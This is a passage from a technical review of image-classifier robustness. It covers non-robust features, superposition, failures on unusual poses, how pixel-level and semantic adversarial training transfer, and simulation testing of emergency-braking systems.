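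To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A network trained on it still labelled 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the same method gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. Only the perturbations connected the training images with their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the labelled classes, such as cats.

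One objection is that the attack might add a faint trace of a visible cat. A variant of the experiment addresses this by giving all images in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog is labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call the dogs in the test set cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. These scores are lower but are stronger evidence, because relying on the visible shapes would have led to wrong answers.

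Later experiments have reproduced the result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five sets of medical images and did better than chance on all of them. On tissue slides, for example, the new network scored 59%, compared with 11% for guessing and 89% for normal training.

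Non-robust features can also explain why an attack made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the original attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

The experiment shows that these patterns are enough to reach 63%, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them. It also doesn't rule out other causes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had built perturbations that fooled a network but taught a new one nothing useful. And the patterns may not be completely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels computers had given to adversarial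 images and did much better than chance on most of the images.

If a classifier fails because of fragile patterns in its training data, removing them should make it more robust. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. However, this method is no substitute for adversarial training. When Crawford and colleagues repeated it, robust accuracy was 42.2% at an L∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%.

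### What later work has changed

Crawford and colleagues tried to separate perturbations that use patterns in the data from what they call bugs, which exploit a quirk of one network. They trained four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting values. If a perturbation also changes these networks' answers, it probably uses a pattern in the data, and if it hardly affects them, it is probably a bug.

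For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of the successful attacks at a budget of 3/255 hardly affected the other four networks. At the usual budget of 8/255, the share was 0.2%, so non-robust features seem to explain nearly all the successful attacks at that budget. For the adversarially trained network, however, about 37% of the attacks that still worked at 8/255 looked like bugs. One weakness of the method is that the networks share a design as well as data, so a flaw in the design would look like a pattern in the data.

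Bugs are also easier to undo by altering the image. The researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images they had built to fool only one network, and that network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time after the same changes.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. Their small test network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. The directions for 100 features can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. If 50 features each pass 1% of their activity to a target feature, raising all 50 by 0.2 raises the target by 0.1. Small effects add up as they do in the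 linear example, but across features instead of pixels.

In these small networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-sized image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could only show the second effect, and only indirectly, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a real network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with non-robust features. In a toy network with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones. But the robust features were built to be 30 times larger, so it isn't surprising that the network dropped the smaller ones first.

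Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled it by following the gradient from random noise until the network was at least 90% confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions. A set that extends in almost every direction should be within a small change of almost every image. Consistent with this, across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional sets had lower robust accuracy.

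However, their simplified geometric model doesn't predict perturbations as small as the ones attackers find. In the model, going from few dimensions to all of them cuts the squared distance between a random image and the set from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, still 14 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

Fragile patterns also seem to cause errors when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unmodified images in ImageNet's validation set. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, as expected from its higher accuracy on unmodified images, but only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140, or 4.3% of the set. Once the finest detail was removed from those 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

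Fine detail alone did not mislead the network. When the researchers moved it from one of these images to another picture, the network gave that picture the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but about as many others joined it. Any two networks will disagree about some borderline pictures, which may explain part of this turnover.

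With none of these accounts can a developer name what went wrong in a particular image, because the perturbation is a direction in pixel space and changes a pattern that has no name.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues used a 3D renderer to change an object's pose while keeping everything else fixed, so they could name the property they had changed. They rendered each of 30 objects at random positions, with every angle of rotation equally likely, under bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, Inception-v3 correctly labeled only 3.09% of the images, hence the 97% error rate mentioned earlier.

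When rotations are sampled uniformly, the top of the object points below the horizontal about half the time, but buses on real roads are almost never upside down. Distances also varied widely, and most of the correct answers were for objects near the camera. The 3.09% is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in traffic.

Failures filled most of the space here, whereas Ruiz and colleagues had found a region of failures among mostly correct answers. 83% of sampled poses fooled the network on all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. The wrong answers also varied widely, and the search produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across the 30 objects. Median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones, so ignoring low-confidence answers would remove some errors but also many correct answers.

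Accuracy was low under all three lighting settings, so in that sense lighting mattered less than pose. But for the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst lighting settings, which is a lot when overall accuracy is about 3%.

Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time to see how small a change could flip the label. The table shows medians.

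| What changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Tilt sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.17° |
| Turn left or right (yaw) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |

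The starting poses came from the random search, so the classifier may already have been close to failing on many of them. It might still recognize a bus after a larger tilt if the bus was first upright and seen from the front.

The specific wrong labels suggest that the classifiers share some weaknesses, and they are better evidence of this than the error rates. Of the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5%, for the 13 objects that both datasets included. But AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so its 99.9% is little evidence of a weakness shared with Inception-v3. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%, compared with about 0.1% if they had picked evenly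 among the 999 wrong labels.

Alcorn and colleagues suggest two explanations. People tend to photograph objects in common poses, so ImageNet may contain very few overturned buses. The networks may also be oversensitive to small changes in poses they were trained on.

All four models are old, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Some newer models still change their answers when the picture shifts slightly, as Shifman and Weiss found with DINOv2 and Rosenfeld and colleagues found with GPT-4o. But a model that fails on such small shifts might still recognise a fire engine lying on its roof.

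### From a requirement to a named factor

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for the factor behind a failure. It starts with a requirement for how a system should behave, such as that a car will not accelerate if another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The other vehicle's colour shouldn't matter, so changing it is a fair test.

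Write P for the situation, Q for the required behaviour and N for the network. Let x be an image and x′ the same image after an edit to an irrelevant feature. The network is robust if, for every such edit:

(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))) ⇒ (P(x′) ⇒ Q(N(x′))).

A network that meets the requirement on the original image must also meet it on the edited one. Its output can change as long as it still meets the requirement. For example, a driving network could brake harder for a red car than for a black one and still pass.

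A person lists the irrelevant features as a tree. "Vehicle in front" might branch into type and colour, type into truck, bus and sedan, and colour into black, green and blue. Each branch can also have a blank for things nobody thought of. The search then works down the tree:

1. Take 100 images on which the network meets the requirement, and use an image editor to make ten changes to each, such as replacing the vehicle in front.
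2. Run the network on the 1,000 results and keep the ones that break the requirement.
3. Have a vision-language model describe how each failing image differs from its original, and group similar descriptions.
4. Treat the largest groups as suspects, then return to the original images and change only those features.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network trained in the CARLA simulator, an object detector for an experimental NASA rover, and a network that finds rocks in pictures from Mars. On average, 16.3% of the tests broke a requirement. For the driving network and the 10-metre rule, making the vehicle green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, making it blue in 11.3%, and changing it to a truck in 10.5%. Using the search, they also found that teal caused failures, although teal was not in the tree.

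In the Mars tests, the network was required to detect big rocks. Adding a dust storm made it miss them in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. The available Mars images contained no dust storms, so a test set drawn from them could not have revealed the dust storm failures.

The editor can accidentally change the situation that the requirement describes, for instance by removing the rocks. According to automatic checks, 93.4% of the edited images, and 99.7% of the Mars images, still showed the right situation. At that rate, about three in 1,000 Mars images would be invalid, too few to explain the 24 failures in the dust storm. However, the check only tested whether the picture contained big rocks, and dust can make a rock very hard to see without hiding it completely.

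### Is the named factor the cause?

A developer can collect pictures of green vehicles. But "green" might only go together with the real cause.

Step 4 of the search gives better evidence than step 3 about why the classifier fails, because it changes the suspected feature on purpose and measures the failure rate again. Step 3 only identifies what the failing images have in common, which can't establish the cause. If the editor happened to paint 70% of all vehicles blue, about 70% of the failures would involve blue vehicles even if colour made no difference.

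An edit may change more than its name suggests. The driving network learned from CARLA's images, so any edit that makes a picture look less like them might confuse it. But the green edits caused more failures than the blue ones, and this can't easily explain the difference, since the same editor made both. Something about the green edits in particular caused the extra failures.

The cause could still be something other than the colour of vehicles. For example, the network might have learned to accelerate when there is green ahead, because green traffic lights mean go. In that case, green signs and awnings could also cause failures, and collecting images of green cars would fix only part of the problem. A tester could check this by putting a green object other than a vehicle in the same part of the picture. The combined edits also suggest that colour isn't the only factor, since green trucks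 caused failures in 25.5% of tests, a lower rate than for green vehicles in general.

Sometimes no named feature accounts for most of the failures. Mozumder and colleagues tested the requirement that a car in the leftmost lane, away from an intersection, should not steer left. Changing the whole background caused violations in 90.3% of tests. The search then tried narrower changes. The worst combination they report, lighting together with a traffic-light pole, caused violations in 51.3%. The remaining failures may come from features the search didn't isolate, several small changes acting together, or the editor.

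A 3D renderer can establish the cause of a failure more firmly than an image editor can. When Alcorn and colleagues tilted a bus and the label changed, the tilt must have caused it, because they had changed nothing else. A pixel-level test also isolates the cause, since the perturbation is the only difference between the two images, but the perturbation has no name, as a tilt does. Adversarial training doesn't need one because it trains directly on the perturbed images.

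Identifying the cause of a failure doesn't guarantee a repair. Alcorn and colleagues added failing poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training data. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects from the same classes that weren't used in training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned to recognise 30 particular 3D models from every side. To make it recognise overturned buses in general, a developer would need to train it on pictures of many different buses and test it on others.

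## Does passing one test predict passing the other?

When researchers run both kinds of test on the same models, a good score on one is usually weak evidence of a good score on the other. Training a classifier against small pixel changes gives it little protection from rotations and changes of colour, and can make it worse at handling them. Training on rotated images gives almost no protection from small pixel changes. Random noise is the main exception, because a classifier that withstands small adversarial changes can often tolerate more noise.

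### Rotations and shifts

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 network normally, one against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and one against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They ran both attacks on 1,000 test images. The semantic attack tries the small rotations and shifts one by one, so a network can't get a good score by masking its gradients.

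The ordinary network classified 95.7% of unmodified images correctly, but only 5.9% under rotations and shifts and 0% under the L∞ attack. The L∞-trained network scored 71.0% under the L∞ attack and about 9% under rotations and shifts. The rotation-trained network scored about 83% under rotations and shifts and 0% under the L∞ attack. The gaps were wider in the same experiment on handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The L∞-trained network scored 91.4% on the test it was trained for and 0.2% on the other, and the rotation-trained network scored 94.6% and 0%.

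A network can learn to withstand both rotations and pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever attack was worse for each image, and it withstood both on 65.7% of images. That is about five percentage points below the score of a network trained and tested only on the L∞ pixel attack. Combining a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change cut the first network's accuracy to 56.0%, so some images that survive each attack separately fail when the two are combined.

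### Colour and geometry together

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Each change has one setting, such as the angle of rotation, which the attack adjusts by PGD within a fixed range. The attack also searches for the most damaging order in which to apply the changes. The table gives results for three ResNet-50 networks. The researchers produced the last one by further training an L∞-trained network on combinations of the five changes and L∞ perturbations.

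| Training | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, five changes | ImageNet, unmodified | ImageNet, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| L∞ attacks | 87.0% | 21.3% | 62.4% | 9.0% |
| Combined attacks | 82.3% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 38.9% |

L∞ training roughly halved accuracy under the semantic attack on both datasets. The L∞-trained networks were also less accurate on unmodified images, but this explains only part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 46% of its clean accuracy under the attack, while the L∞-trained network kept 24%. Three L∞-trained networks of another design scored between 7.9% and 9.8%, compared with 29.9% for an ordinary network of that design.

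The gap between the ordinary network and the L∞-trained one grew with the number of changes. On ImageNet, changing only the hue left the ordinary network with 67% of its clean accuracy and the L∞-trained one with 61%. With all five changes, they kept about 28% and 14%.

Hsiung and colleagues also tested two networks trained on perturbations limited by a perceptual distance, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them instead of by their pixel values. This measure is meant to be closer to how people judge similarity. The two networks scored 17.5% and 12.2% under the five changes, so replacing the norm with a perceptual distance didn't solve the problem.

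The network trained on combined attacks did much better, but its training used the same five changes as the test, so its score is no evidence of how it would handle fog or an unusual camera angle. It also scored only 18.8% on CIFAR-10 when the attack added an L∞ perturbation to the five changes, compared with 3.7% for the L∞-trained network and zero for the ordinary one.

### Edited faces

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked face-recognition networks with an image generator that edits one attribute of a photographed face, such as hair colour, expression or eyeglasses. The attack searches for an edit that makes the network mistake the face for a particular other person's. An adversarially trained network was 46.7% accurate under PGD and 10% accurate under these edits.

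The edits are only partly semantic, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that pixel-level training doesn't carry over. Qiu and colleagues first tried a simple version of the attack that adjusts one number, which sets how far the face moves from, say, no glasses to glasses. It succeeded at most 0.31% of the time against four ordinary networks. The version that worked mixes the generator's internal features for the original and edited faces, choosing a separate weight for every feature at every location. This gives the attack thousands of numbers to adjust, and it succeeded up to 100% of the time against an ordinary network.

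The 10% mostly reflects a high-dimensional search inside a generator, and is much weaker evidence about whether face recognition still works when someone wears a new pair of glasses. It may even be a slight improvement, since the attack fooled ordinary networks almost every time. In a study with 77 participants, people chose the edited faces as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

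The result is clearer for coarse edits, such as changes to an object's shape or location, because pixel-level adversarial training leaves classifiers less robust to them than ordinary training does. An image generator works in stages, so a tester can make these edits by adjusting the numbers in its early layers, while adjusting the later layers changes fine detail.

### Noise, corruption and new photographs

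A formula tested by Ford and colleagues gives a reason to expect pixel-level training to help with random noise. Under this formula, the amount of noise a classifier can tolerate at a given error rate is proportional to the distance to the nearest error, so doubling that distance doubles the tolerable noise.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that this relation holds for linear classifiers and for networks whose decision boundaries curve only a little. It fails for some networks, such as the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained. The argument also does not apply to natural changes whose size a norm measures badly, such as a new viewpoint.

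*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares ordinary ImageNet networks with 20 adversarially trained ones, covering two network designs, two norms and five budgets for each norm. One test was ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog to ordinary photographs. Each network's accuracy on it was roughly the same fraction of its clean accuracy, so adversarial training made no difference to ImageNet-C beyond lowering accuracy in general.

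The other test was ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show objects rotated, against unusual backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. The adversarially trained networks lost a larger fraction of their clean accuracy on it than the ordinary ones did. The paper attributes this to the adversarially trained networks' greater reliance on spurious features, which are things that often appear with an object without being part of it, such as a road behind a bus. ObjectNet removes such clues, while blurring a photograph leaves the road in place.

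Some more favourable evidence comes from models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested several versions of such a model, each with a different image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers). Versions with recent adversarially trained encoders called AdvXL withstood every type of corruption better, at every severity, than versions with earlier robust encoders. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, so stronger pixel-level training may not be the reason.

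Resistance to small perturbations carries over to new kinds of picture. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind absent from training. Both robust accuracy and certified robustness carried over, though visual similarity between the old and new images poorly predicted how much. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tend to have higher robust accuracy on variants of it. Both studies applied pixel-level tests to unfamiliar images. A network might resist small perturbations to the photographs of overturned buses it recognises, and still fail to recognise most overturned buses.

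### Does semantic training help against pixel attacks?

*Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether robustness to pixel-level perturbations transfers to semantic changes, and vice versa, on four sets of images. The semantic changes were scaling digits by up to 30%, rotating clothing and prostate tissue by up to 45 degrees, and varying the extent of a smile on faces. The face classifier had to identify gender, which a smile doesn't alter. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD, then under the semantic change.

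| Images and semantic change | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD | Trained on the semantic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, scaling | 9.8% / 82.4% | 78.4% / 84.1% | 12.4% / 95.8% |
| Clothing, rotation | 6.2% / 75.0% | 70.4% / 76.4% | 7.9% / 86.6% |
| Faces, smiling | 10.4% / 88.3% | 90.5% / 90.7% | 35.8% / 94.2% |
| Prostate tissue, rotation | 1.4% / 80.7% | 33.5% / 78.9% | 8.4% / 87.9% |

PGD training had little effect on accuracy on the semantic test, changing it by between −1.8 and +2.4 percentage points. Semantic training raised accuracy under PGD by two or three points on digits and clothing, seven on tissue and 25 on faces.

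The result for faces stands out and is not limited to PGD, since the smile-trained network also scored between 34% and 42% under the other pixel-perturbation attacks. The editing tool may explain this. A program can rotate or scale an image exactly, but Gao and colleagues changed the smiles with a neural network, which redraws the whole face and probably leaves small errors all over it. Training on these images may have accidentally given the classifier some training on pixel-level changes too.

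Some of these figures may be misleading. The rotation-trained tissue classifier scored 76.2% on unmodified images and 87.9% under attack. A search for the worst rotation should never raise accuracy if it can also leave the image unrotated, so either the attack was weak or the two measurements weren't comparable. The PGD-trained face classifier scored 90.5% under PGD but only 55.4% under an attack that uses a trained noise generator, so the 90.5% figure greatly overstates its robustness.

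Even among semantic changes, robustness to one doesn't always transfer to another. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with translucent geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in new colours. A developer who trains on semantic failures therefore can't assume the benefit extends to every change of the same general type.

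### Do the rankings agree?

For choosing between models, it may be enough that the two tests rank them the same way. Hsiung and colleagues compared the two tests' rankings of the top ten models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ list, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between AutoAttack and their combined attack was 0.36 when the combined attack applied its changes in random order and 0.38 when it searched for the best order.

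These numbers are weak evidence. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.81. Results from the two versions of the combined attack also correlated weakly (0.16), although the versions differ only in how they order the changes. Models at the top of a leaderboard have similar scores, so small differences can easily change their ranking.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tests whether resistance to attacks or artificial corruption predicts performance on new sets of real photographs. Since more accurate models tend to do better on everything, it uses effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's clean accuracy would predict. For example, if models with 75% clean accuracy usually score 60% on the new photographs, a model that scores 63% has an effective robustness of three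 points. Eight comparisons gave correlations between −0.26 and 0.61. The paper calls these weak, which is fair for most of them but slightly understates the 0.61.

Clean accuracy is often a better guide than L∞ robustness to accuracy on new photographs. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that, for many changes between sets of real photographs, accuracy on the new set rises linearly with accuracy on the old one. Models trained in the ordinary way have almost no L∞ robustness, however accurate they are, while some less accurate models trained for it have substantial robustness. Ranking models by robust accuracy can therefore put a model with 87% clean accuracy far above one with 95%, and the order could easily reverse on new photographs.

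Some individual tests may predict robustness to pixel-level attacks better than an average across many tests does. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares robust accuracy at three perturbation budgets with scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a model resembles human brains or behaviour. Average scores on the human-likeness benchmarks were only weakly correlated with robust accuracy. But several individual benchmarks were strongly correlated with it even at the largest budgets, and many of those measure how much a model relies on texture. This fits the idea that pixel-level attacks exploit fine patterns, but it needs testing on new models because a few of the 318 correlations (106 benchmarks at three budgets) would be strong by chance.

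The largest recent comparisons mostly cover visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues' tests of 36 models included random colour changes, inserted objects and corruption, but no gradient-based attack. The best model, DINOv2-G, changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 10.3% of images on average. It was trained on 142 million images, yet models trained on about 155 times as many did no better. Larger models usually have more training data too. When the researchers separated the two effects, ten times more data lowered the failure rate by about half a percentage point, while a model ten times larger lowered it by 12.5 points. None of these results suggests that DINOv2-G would pass a pixel-level test, since ordinary training alone rarely produces that kind of robustness.

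In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models that accept both images and text. How bad a picture looked to a person did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. On one set of questions, a large change in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild glass-like blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3, although a flip may also change the right answer to a question about what is above what.

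The ranking of these models differed between the two sets of questions. InternVL3.5-14B had the lowest error score of nine models on one set and the seventh lowest on the other, and the rank correlation across all nine was only about 0.2. The scores include mistakes on unaltered pictures, so part of the disagreement reflects the questions rather than robustness. Still, if the ranking isn't stable across two sets of questions even with the same 49 changes, a pixel-level test is unlikely to predict it.

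Some models do lead more consistently across tests. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested several image-and-text models on naturally difficult photographs, misleading text within images and pictures built from adversarial descriptions. SigLIP2 did best in nearly all of the tests. The paper tentatively attributes this lead to more varied training data; L∞ budgets played no part in it. CLIP, an earlier model of the same type, scored 38.25% on the pictures built from descriptions.

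### Why the training doesn't carry over

The simplest explanation is that the two tests allow different images. Adversarial training lowers the loss everywhere within a small distance of each training image, usually an L∞ distance of 8/255. Adding 0.2 to every pixel value, which makes a picture noticeably brighter, is a change of 51/255, more than six times that limit. Even shifting the image by one pixel usually exceeds it. Training within 8/255 never includes such images, so there is no direct reason for the network to improve on them.

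The same reasoning works in reverse. Training on rotations flattens the loss as the angle changes, but the angle is a single setting, and a small colour image can change in 3,072 independent directions. The loss remains as steep as before in nearly all of those directions, and PGD can use them. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss for selected images while varying one semantic setting at a time. The network trained on combined attacks had flatter and lower curves than the ordinary and L∞-trained networks, which fits this explanation.

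Distance can't be the only factor, though. Pixel-level training can still help against random noise that moves an image many times farther than the usual L2 budget, because very little of the noise points towards the nearest error. A rotation moves the image in one particular direction, and the network may be sensitive to that direction.

Hsiung and colleagues found that pixel-level training halved accuracy under large semantic changes, although the explanation also predicts that it should have no effect. Spurious features could account for some of the harm when the background or viewpoint changes. Tramèr and Boneh offer another reason, using a simplified classification problem in which robustness to one attack rules out robustness to the other.

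A hypothetical image has one strong pixel and 3,072 weak ones. The strong pixel averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each weak pixel averages +0.036 or −0.036, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel is right 97.7% of the time, and so is one that adds up all the weak pixels.

If an attacker changes every value by 0.072, the average of the weak pixels switches sign, and the accuracy of the classifier that adds them up falls to 2.3%. The classifier that uses the strong pixel still gets 96.8% right. A small rotation or shift can instead make that classifier fail by moving the strong pixel to a position it doesn't read. The weak pixels are only rearranged, so their sum stays the same. Pixel-level training rewards the network for relying on the strong pixel, which a rotation can move out of place.

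Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier faces this conflict in their model. If the strong pixel can move to many places, the average error rate over the two attacks is close to 50% at best, which is no better than guessing. The conflict is less severe on real photographs, where their CIFAR-10 network classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks. The network must have learned some features that remain useful under both, but it classified all of its training images correctly under attack, so it may also have memorised many of them.

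## When does a misclassification lead to an accident?

A wrong label can cause an accident by changing when a driving system brakes or steers. Whether an accident follows depends on how far away the object is, how fast the car is going, how long the error lasts and how the rest of the system responds.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 13.9²/16, or about 12 m, to stop. If its detector misses a stationary obstacle for half a second, the car covers about 7 m before it starts braking, so it needs 19 m in total. The table shows the outcome for three distances at which the detector should first have responded.

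| Distance to obstacle | No miss | Half-second miss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops 28 m short | Stops 21 m short |
| 17 m | Stops 5 m short | Hits it at 20 km/h |
| 10 m | Hits it at 21 km/h | Hits it at 43 km/h |

A misclassification causes a collision only if it starts when the car is between 12 and 19 m from the obstacle. One that starts farther away is harmless. At closer range, the car can't stop in time even if it classifies the obstacle correctly, but a misclassification makes the crash much worse.

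A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 15 in that half second, and the car travels only about 46 cm between pictures. Fifteen misses lower a classifier's accuracy by the same amount whether they come in a row at 17 m and cause a collision or are scattered over a long drive and probably do nothing.

Accidents can also happen when every label is correct. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. It found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 simulated tests and traced them to 15 causes in the planning logic. "Hazardous" here covers collisions, but also a car that gets stuck or never finishes its route. The researchers' patches for four of the causes eliminated the resulting problems, which a better classifier wouldn't have fixed.

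### Closing the loop

A system-level failure occurs when the whole vehicle violates a requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from other cars. Testers look for these failures with a closed-loop test, a simulation in which the system's actions affect its next input. At each time step, the simulator draws the camera's view, the classifier labels it, the controller sets the braking force, and the simulator moves the car. A test on recorded images stops after the label, and the next image is the same whether or not the system would have braked in time.

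The requirement has to be precise enough for a program to check. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. They write the requirement to stay at least 2 m from an obstacle as:

G_[0,T] (‖x_car − x_obstacle‖₂ ≥ 2).

G means "at every moment" from the start of the run to time T, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The logic also gives every run a score, which for this requirement is the smallest distance during the run minus 2. A car that gets no closer than 3.5 m scores +1.5, and one that gets as close as 0.5 m scores −1.5. A search can therefore lower the score gradually, much as a search over pixel changes raises a classifier's loss. Falsification is the search for a run with a negative score.

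### The emergency-braking study

Nobody can test every possible picture at every speed and distance. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, first work out where a wrong label could matter, and search for wrong labels only there:

1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate many combinations of speed and distance, and record which are safe.
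2. Do the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for pictures from this region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the full simulation with those pictures and check whether the car breaks the requirement.

In the braking example, if a wrong classification means a half-second miss, the region of uncertainty at 50 km/h runs from 12 to 19 m. The tester doesn't need to look at any images from distances outside that range.

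The simulated car approached a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. When the cars were within 30 m of each other, a radar measured the distance between them. Beyond 30 m, the system relied on a camera and an image classifier for an early warning, so the region of uncertainty lay entirely beyond that distance. The experiment required only that the cars not collide, which is a weaker requirement than keeping them 2 m apart.

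For the image search, they placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 combinations spread evenly over the three settings. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and miss those in the middle of the road. They then put some of AlexNet's misses into the full simulation, where the score is positive if the car avoids a collision and negative if it doesn't.

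| Starting speed | Starting distance | Score | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Yes |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Yes |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No |

To check that the wrong label caused the collisions, the researchers moved the other car sideways to where AlexNet should recognise it, and kept the speed and distance the same. Both collisions disappeared, and the score rose from −23.86 to 9.09 at 27 mph and from −24.38 to 12.41 at 31 mph.

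Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, but the search found one car it missed among many correct answers. That car was 4.9 m away, a distance at which the braking system doesn't use the classifier. The simulated car crashed from that distance at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whatever label the classifier gave. Fixing this error would improve the classifier's accuracy without preventing any of those crashes.

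The collisions also depended on the controller. At 25 mph, a car can stop within the radar's 30 m range by braking gently, at about 2.1 m/s². Yet the simulated car crashed when it missed the camera's warning at 40 m. It also avoided a crash from 35 m at 24 mph, although simple braking arithmetic would make that start more dangerous. The paper doesn't explain either result, but they suggest that the controller relied heavily on the early warning. If so, a better controller might have prevented the crashes with the same classifier.

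The method also assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst case. That's reasonable for braking, where missing the obstacle throughout is worse than missing it occasionally. It's a less reasonable assumption for steering, where a system whose output keeps changing might do worse than one that is consistently wrong.

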